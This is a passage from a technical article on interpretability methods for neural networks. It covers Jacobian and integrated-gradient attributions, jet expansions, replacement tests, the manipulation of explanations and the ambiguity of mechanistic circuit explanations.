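exactly, as long as f is continuous and changes slope only at isolated points on the line. For the sigmoid between 6 and 0, the average slope is 0.083 instead of 0.0025, and it gives the correct change of 0.50.

The average is exact for that pair of inputs, but it may not predict the effect of moving from x to any other input. If the path has plateaus, the average also comes mostly from the steep part, where the activations are mixtures that may not occur in any text. The software can also miss a narrow jump. If the jump takes up 2% of the path, the chance that any of ten evenly spaced points lands in it is about 20%. Missed jumps might help explain the large errors that Zhang and Wang found on factual recall, even with ten steps of integrated gradients.

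### Higher-order and jet expansions

Another remedy is to add higher derivatives. The running example is a quadratic function, so its second-order expansion is exact everywhere. Higher derivatives help less with the sigmoid. When its input moves from 6 to 0, expansions of order one to four predict decreases of 0.015, 0.059, 0.146 and 0.275, compared with the true 0.50. The series converges only for steps shorter than √(6² + π²), about 6.8. For a move from 6 to −1, adding more terms therefore eventually makes the prediction worse.

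Chen, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, use such expansions to split a network's output into contributions from different routes. A jet of order k is the Taylor polynomial of a function up to order k, treated as a function in its own right. Suppose a block γ receives the sum of two vectors, x_1 and x_2. The nonlinear function γ(x_1 + x_2) doesn't separate into a part for each vector, so they expand γ once around x_1 and once around x_2, evaluate both polynomials at the sum, and take a weighted average:

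γ(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 · (jet around x_1) + w_2 · (jet around x_2) + remainder,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Repeating this for every block gives 2^L routes through a network with L blocks. The logit lens is the special case that expands the last normalisation to order zero around an intermediate activation.

The choice of weights can greatly affect the approximation. If γ is the sigmoid and the input 6 is the sum of 5 and 1, the first-order jet around 5 gives 1.00, which is close to the true value of 0.9975. The jet around 1 gives 1.71, because it extends a fairly steep line over a distance of 5. Weighting the two jets equally gives 1.36.

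The remainder doesn't have to vanish as k grows, because the expansion points stay a fixed distance from the actual input. Chen and colleagues therefore present their expansions as exact rewritings with a remainder, not as approximations. In practice the remainder can be small. They report that, over 100 sentences, the logits of the expansions had an average cosine similarity close to 1 with the real logits of several GPT models. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the logit lens works poorly, higher orders gave more meaningful readouts.

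However, the cosine similarity between logits can be high even when the predictions differ. The logit vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but predict different tokens. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, but it can bring the cosine close to 1. Chen and colleagues can also tune the weights separately for each input to bring the expansion closer to the model's output, so some of the agreement may come from this tuning. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, with weights chosen on other texts, would be a stricter measure.

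### Several local models

A third option is to divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own linear description. For the sigmoid, we could use 0 below x = −2, the line 0.5 + 0.25x between −2 and 2, and 1 above 2. The error is then at most 0.12. Hernandez and colleagues similarly computed a separate map for each relation.

This option suits plateaus because a constant may be enough within each region. But the description now includes a rule for choosing the group, and that rule may contain most of the computation. If the sub-network detects whether a text is in French, "use map 1 for French and map 2 otherwise" doesn't explain how it does so. With enough groups, the description also becomes a table of memorised examples, so the test should use new inputs.

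### The replacement test

The step-size test examines one input at a time. To test a summary of the whole dataset, such as a mean Jacobian M, we can put it in place of the sub-network and run the model. The replacement computes

ŷ = ȳ + M(x − μ),

where μ and ȳ are the sub-network's mean input and mean output. M has to stay the same for every input. A frozen Jacobian recomputed at each input can reproduce the output exactly, so it would pass the test without summarising anything.

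Replacing an unimportant sub-network with anything would barely raise the model's loss, so the rise is hard to interpret without comparisons. One comparison is mean ablation, which replaces the output with ȳ and corresponds to setting M to zero. Another is a fitted linear map, which replaces M with the least-squares slope W. Suppose the loss is 3.00 for the original model, 3.40 with mean ablation, 3.20 with the mean Jacobian and 3.10 with the fitted map. The mean Jacobian then removes 50% of the loss increase caused by mean ablation, and the fitted map removes 75%.

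Farnik and colleagues scale the loss similarly when they evaluate SAE reconstructions, but they compare it with the loss after setting the activations to zero. The activations may never be zero in normal use, and zeroing them can do much more damage. If zero ablation raised the loss to 4.00 in this example, the same mean Jacobian would appear to recover 80%.

The gap between the mean Jacobian and the fitted map can reveal saturation. As in the earlier example with two clusters, suppose the input to a sigmoid is close to −6 half the time and close to 6 the other half. The mean output is 0.5 and the mean slope is 0.0025, so the mean Jacobian predicts outputs of 0.485 and 0.515. Its mean squared error is only 6% lower than that of mean ablation. A fitted line with a slope of 0.083 gives almost exactly the right outputs, 0.0025 and 0.9975. The sub-network is nearly linear on this data, but its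 derivatives don't show this. If the fitted map also predicts poorly, no single linear map of these inputs will fit well, and several local models may be worth trying.

A fitted map can score well without describing the mechanism. In sub-networks that include attention, the least-squares slope can include the influence of other token positions that happen to vary with x, as an earlier example showed. The fit should also use different texts from the test, since a matrix with nearly 17 million entries can fit noise.

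Later layers can make a replacement look better than it is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that a layer adjusts its update when the previous layer's contribution changes, and sometimes restores what is missing. The loss then reflects both the replacement and the later layers' corrections. To separate them, we can also measure the error ŷ − y at the sub-network's own output, before later layers change it.

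## What derivatives and activations leave undetermined

Suppose a sub-network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. This is the logical function AND, and a single ReLU neuron can compute it in many ways, including

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1.5) and h(x) = 10 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1.9).

The two functions agree on all four inputs, but their derivatives differ.

| | f | h |
|---|---|---|
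| Jacobian at (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (10, 10) |
| Jacobian at the other three inputs | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean Jacobian | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Least-squares slope | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

None of these numbers contains any measurement error, so more precise measurements would not remove the disagreement.

### Values do not fix slopes

For any k above 1, the neuron k ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − (2 − 1/k)) computes AND and has slope k at (1, 1). With a second neuron, 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1.25) − 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1.75) also computes AND, and its Jacobian is zero at all four inputs. The Stein identity equates the mean Jacobian with the least-squares slope for Gaussian inputs. It doesn't apply to four isolated points, so the agreement between the mean Jacobian and the least-squares slope for f is a coincidence.

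The Jacobian also misses a large effect at (1, 0), where it is zero for both f and h even though setting x_2 to 1 raises the output by 1. This is the same problem as saturation, and a large enough change in the input reveals the effect.

Data that includes inputs other than 0 and 1 can distinguish f from h. For example, at (1, 0.8), f outputs 0.6 and h outputs 0. But if the inputs are always 0 or 1, the difference in slope has no consequences. In that case, we should claim only that the sub-network computes AND on these four inputs, and treat its sensitivity to small changes as a separate matter.

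Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove more generally that if the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, the function's values on the surface determine its slopes along the surface but leave its perpendicular slopes free to take any value. In the extreme case of four isolated points, the surface has no dimensions, so every slope is free.

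The simplest example is a bank that discriminates by gender. Its classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. Changing the weights for gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000) leaves every decision the same, because the taxes term subtracts 400 times income and leaves the original 0.1. But someone who reads the weights as importance would now conclude that gender hardly matters.

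As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. Here this gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both classifiers. The Local Interaction Basis does something similar when it drops principal components with almost no variance.

This projection needs care when an input is discrete. Gender has only two values in the example, so the applicants lie on two separate lines. Projecting onto the direction of those lines would delete the gender entry. The example works because Anders and colleagues treat gender as a direction within the data. An activation that records whether a text is in French could cause the same problem. A plane fitted to the whole dataset would keep the direction between French and other texts, but one fitted to an activation's nearest neighbours might lose it.

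### Slopes do not fix values

The Jacobian omits constant offsets, which can greatly affect later layers. For example, a sub-network that outputs x and one that outputs x − 10 have the same Jacobian, but if x is between 0 and 10, a subsequent ReLU passes the first output unchanged and sets the second to zero.

One recorded output determines the offset only if the inputs form one connected region. If they form separate clusters, as in the earlier example of a steep switch from −1 to 1, each cluster needs its own recorded output, because derivatives measured inside the clusters don't determine the jump between them.

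Attributions also depend on the zero point of the input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of an image but take its pixels in different encodings, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs between the networks, as do integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For instance, 3x at x = 1 and 3(x′ + 1) at x′ = 0 are the same function at the same input in two encodings, but gradient times input is 3 in the first and 0 in the second. Using a black image as the baseline in both encodings removes the discrepancy for integrated gradients. An attribution should therefore come with a stated reference point that represents the same input in any encoding.

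### Gains depend on coordinates

Rotating a sub-network's inputs or outputs doesn't change its Jacobian's singular values, but stretching them does. Suppose we describe the input x by z = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. As a function of z, the sub-network is f(A⁻¹z), so by the chain rule its Jacobian is JA⁻¹.

The Jacobian J with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has gains of 6.71 and 2.24, and its strongest input direction is an equal mixture of x_1 and x_2. If we measure x_2 in units a tenth of the size, the rows become (3, 0) and (4, 0.5), the gains become 5.02 and 0.30, and the strongest direction is almost entirely x_1. If we instead use the components of Jx as the input coordinates, the Jacobian becomes the identity matrix and every gain is 1. Gains, effective ranks and the number of near-zero entries therefore depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on the sub-network.

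Some quantities do not depend on that choice:

- The predicted effect of a given change stays the same, because JA⁻¹ times Ad is Jd. So does its effect on a later quantity, gᵀJd.
- The rank of J, meaning the number of its non-zero gains, stays the same. So does the set of changes that have no first-order effect.
- If a layer's input and output share a space and we change both together, the Jacobian becomes AJA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as J.

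In the last case, eigenvalues are preferable to singular values, contrary to the earlier advice. The matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5) is far from normal. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 at both boundaries changes the 3 to 0.03, which makes the matrix nearly normal but leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5. The non-normality that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in language models therefore depends partly on the units of the residual stream.

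Whitening replaces the arbitrary units with units taken from the data. It turns J into JC^½, where C is the activation covariance, and the squared gains become the eigenvalues of JCJᵀ. Changing the coordinates by A beforehand turns J into JA⁻¹ and C into ACAᵀ, so JCJᵀ stays the same. In the example, if x_1 and x_2 both have a variance of 1 in the original units, the smaller unit gives x_2 a variance of 100, and whitening restores the original rows.

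Whitening the input leaves the units of the output arbitrary. We can set them using G, the second moment of the gradient of a later quantity with respect to the output. Combining G with the Jacobian J and the input covariance C gives JCJᵀG, whose eigenvalues do not change under any invertible linear change of coordinates of the input or output. If J is constant and the input changes are unrelated to the gradients, the sum of the eigenvalues is the mean squared first-order effect of those changes on the later quantity.

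The result still depends on the dataset. In the earlier example of massive activations, one channel had a variance of about 7,800 with first tokens included and 1 without them, so whitening would multiply its gain by 88 in the first case and by 1 in the second. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds a related problem in classifiers, where explanations under one measure of distance may not be interchangeable with those under another, even if the classifiers perform about equally well. It recommends reporting the geometry along with the model, and this applies equally to Jacobians.

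### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

A tiny ripple in a function's output can have a large effect on its gradient. For example, x_1 + 0.001 sin(1000x_2) is always within 0.001 of x_1. Its gradient is (1, 1) at x_2 = 0. If x_2 increases by π/1000, or about 0.003, the output is the same but the gradient is (1, −1).

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to a picture of a dog until an image classifier's gradient map, which shows the importance of each pixel, resembled that of a cat picture. They repeated this for 100 randomly chosen images per attribution method, including integrated gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by around 0.001.

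They traced the effect to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so if that surface bends sharply, a short move along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. To address this, they replace each ReLU with a smooth curve before computing the gradient. For a single neuron, they prove that this equals averaging the ReLU's gradient over random noise in the input. Averaging over x_2 in the example above gives (1, 0), which describes the function well at any scale larger than the ripple. But the smoothed gradient belongs to a slightly different network, so it is unsuitable for predicting the smallest changes in the original.

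In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network whose outputs are nearly uniform but whose gradients are large at a chosen place, such as the first word. They merged it with a BERT-based classifier and added the two outputs. On sentiment classification, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but the share of sentences in which the first word had the largest gradient-based attribution rose from 8.3% to 99.5%.

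Integrated gradients were mostly unaffected by this, with a rise from 2.2% to 2.8%. Completeness may explain this, because the facade's output hardly changes between the baseline and the input, so its attributions must sum to nearly zero. Large positive and negative attributions could still cancel, though. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%.

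A classifier's probabilities also leave the gradients of its logits undetermined. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function q(x) of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This adds the gradient of q, which can be anything, to the gradient of each logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an altered image classifier, where heatmaps computed from the logits were strongly distorted while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Differentiating a log-probability, the loss or the difference between two logits is therefore safer, since q cancels in all three. None of these choices would protect against the facade, which Wang and colleagues tested with gradients of the loss.

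The gradients of ordinary classifiers often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a classifier's logits also implicitly model how likely an image is within each class, and that gradients look sensible when this implicit model is accurate. Training that improved the implicit model also improved the gradients.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a different explanation, based on robustness. A small random change u in the input changes the output by about ∇f · u, so the mean squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If we keep only the part of u that points away from the data, this change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-data part. The gradient therefore lies mostly along the data exactly when the model responds weakly to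 off-data noise relative to all noise. They report that several standard ways of training robust image classifiers produce this property.

This suggests checking a sub-network by computing the share of its Jacobian's squared size that lies in directions in which the activations hardly vary. For the bank's altered classifier, this share is over 99.9999%. A large share means that the raw Jacobian mostly describes responses to inputs that don't occur, but it doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the model.

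Dombrowski and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both optimised for misleading gradients. Their results show that correct predictions don't guarantee informative gradients, but they don't show how often ordinary networks have misleading ones.

### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, reduces the effect of small ripples but introduces a different ambiguity. For example, the functions x and min(3x, 2 − x) are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution at x = 1 to be 1 for both. Yet near x = 1, the first function increases with x while the second decreases.

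Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, completeness uses the average output over that distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Both conditions hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different sets of other features.

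Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. By the theorem, for any decision rule, the probability of being right when the output rises and the probability of being right when it falls add up to at most 1 in the worst case over models, which is no better than a coin flip. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours within that range.

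The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks are rich enough. The proof follows the example by holding the function fixed near x and adjusting it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

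A worst case might be rare in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The comparison is a little unfair to integrated gradients, which measures a difference from a baseline rather than a local effect, but people do use it to answer local questions, which it isn't suited to.

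Linear models escape the theorem because the attribution determines their slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient always gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. As printed, their proposition chooses one distance δ for a whole class of models, and this can't work without a limit on curvature. The functions 0 and Kx² both have a slope of 0 at x = 0, and for any fixed δ, a large enough K makes the second one change as much as we like. If the second derivative is at most M, the proposition does hold for small enough δ. (To tell a change of at most δε/2 from one above δε, δ ≤ ε/(2M) is enough.)

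Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar condition with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of possible functions, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. If the function could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one input is not informative, because it doesn't limit the function's values at other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the function's gradients and curvature are low, or if someone has verified the explanation throughout a neighbourhood. A Jacobian published with a step-size test comes closer to meeting the second condition than a Jacobian alone, although testing a few steps doesn't verify a whole neighbourhood.

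The most direct way around the theorem is to run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit change in a feature, and we want to know whether it changes by at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, so running the model at 11 random points in the range has a better than 90% chance of detecting a change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough for ten features at once. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical for checking a few directions identified with a Jacobian, but not for searching a whole residual stream.

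*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that individual scores also fail for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For AND, integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input 0.5, the same scores it gives for the sum 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2. Giving the pair a single score of 1 at least avoids suggesting that each input contributes half on its own.

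### One function, several mechanisms

The larger of two numbers can be computed as x_1 + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) or as x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2). These two networks have the same outputs everywhere and the same Jacobian wherever it exists, so no measurement at their outer boundary can distinguish them. Drawing the boundary around the hidden neuron does distinguish them, because the neuron is on when x_2 is larger in the first network and when x_1 is larger in the second. Setting the hidden neuron to zero also distinguishes them, because the first network then outputs x_1 and the second outputs x_2.

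But even interventions inside a network may leave many explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two common strategies:

1. Find a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that gives the right outputs by itself, and then assign a logic gate to each of its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid assignments each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
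2. Start from an algorithm made of logic gates and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate values when an experimenter changes them. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. No network had just one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

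These counts probably overstate how many different mechanisms there are. A neuron that computes x_1 + x_2 from binary inputs has the values 0, 1 and 2. If we call 1 and 2 "true", it is an OR gate, and if we call only 2 "true", it is an AND gate. The weights and Jacobian are the same in both cases, and the label is ambiguous because making it binary discards part of the neuron's value. Many of the circuits presumably overlap as well. Still, Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations incompatible, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one.

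Stricter tests can eliminate some candidate explanations. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require a proposed explanation to match the network step by step on a stated distribution of inputs. Each step must give the same result as the corresponding part of the network, and replacing that part with the step must leave the final output unchanged. Both conditions must also hold when all the steps up to any given point are combined, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 10%.

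A replacement test can help, as the XOR function shows. XOR can be computed as s − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s = x_1 + x_2 comes from the neuron just described. Suppose we replace s in the first term with one fixed value for "true" and another for "false". Under the AND label, (0, 0) and (1, 0) get the same value and therefore the same output. XOR requires different outputs for these inputs, so the label fails. Under the OR label, with values of 1 and 0, the outputs are 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1 for (1, 1). If we count anything above 0.5 as "true", this is still XOR, so the label passes. But the output for (1, 1) has changed from 0 to −1, so a test that compares exact outputs would reject this label too.

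Palumbo and colleagues regard their requirements as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, so more than one explanation may meet them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the network, since several explanations can serve equally well. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses can defensibly claim only that the proposed algorithm passed specified tests on specified inputs, and that the alternatives the researchers tried did not.
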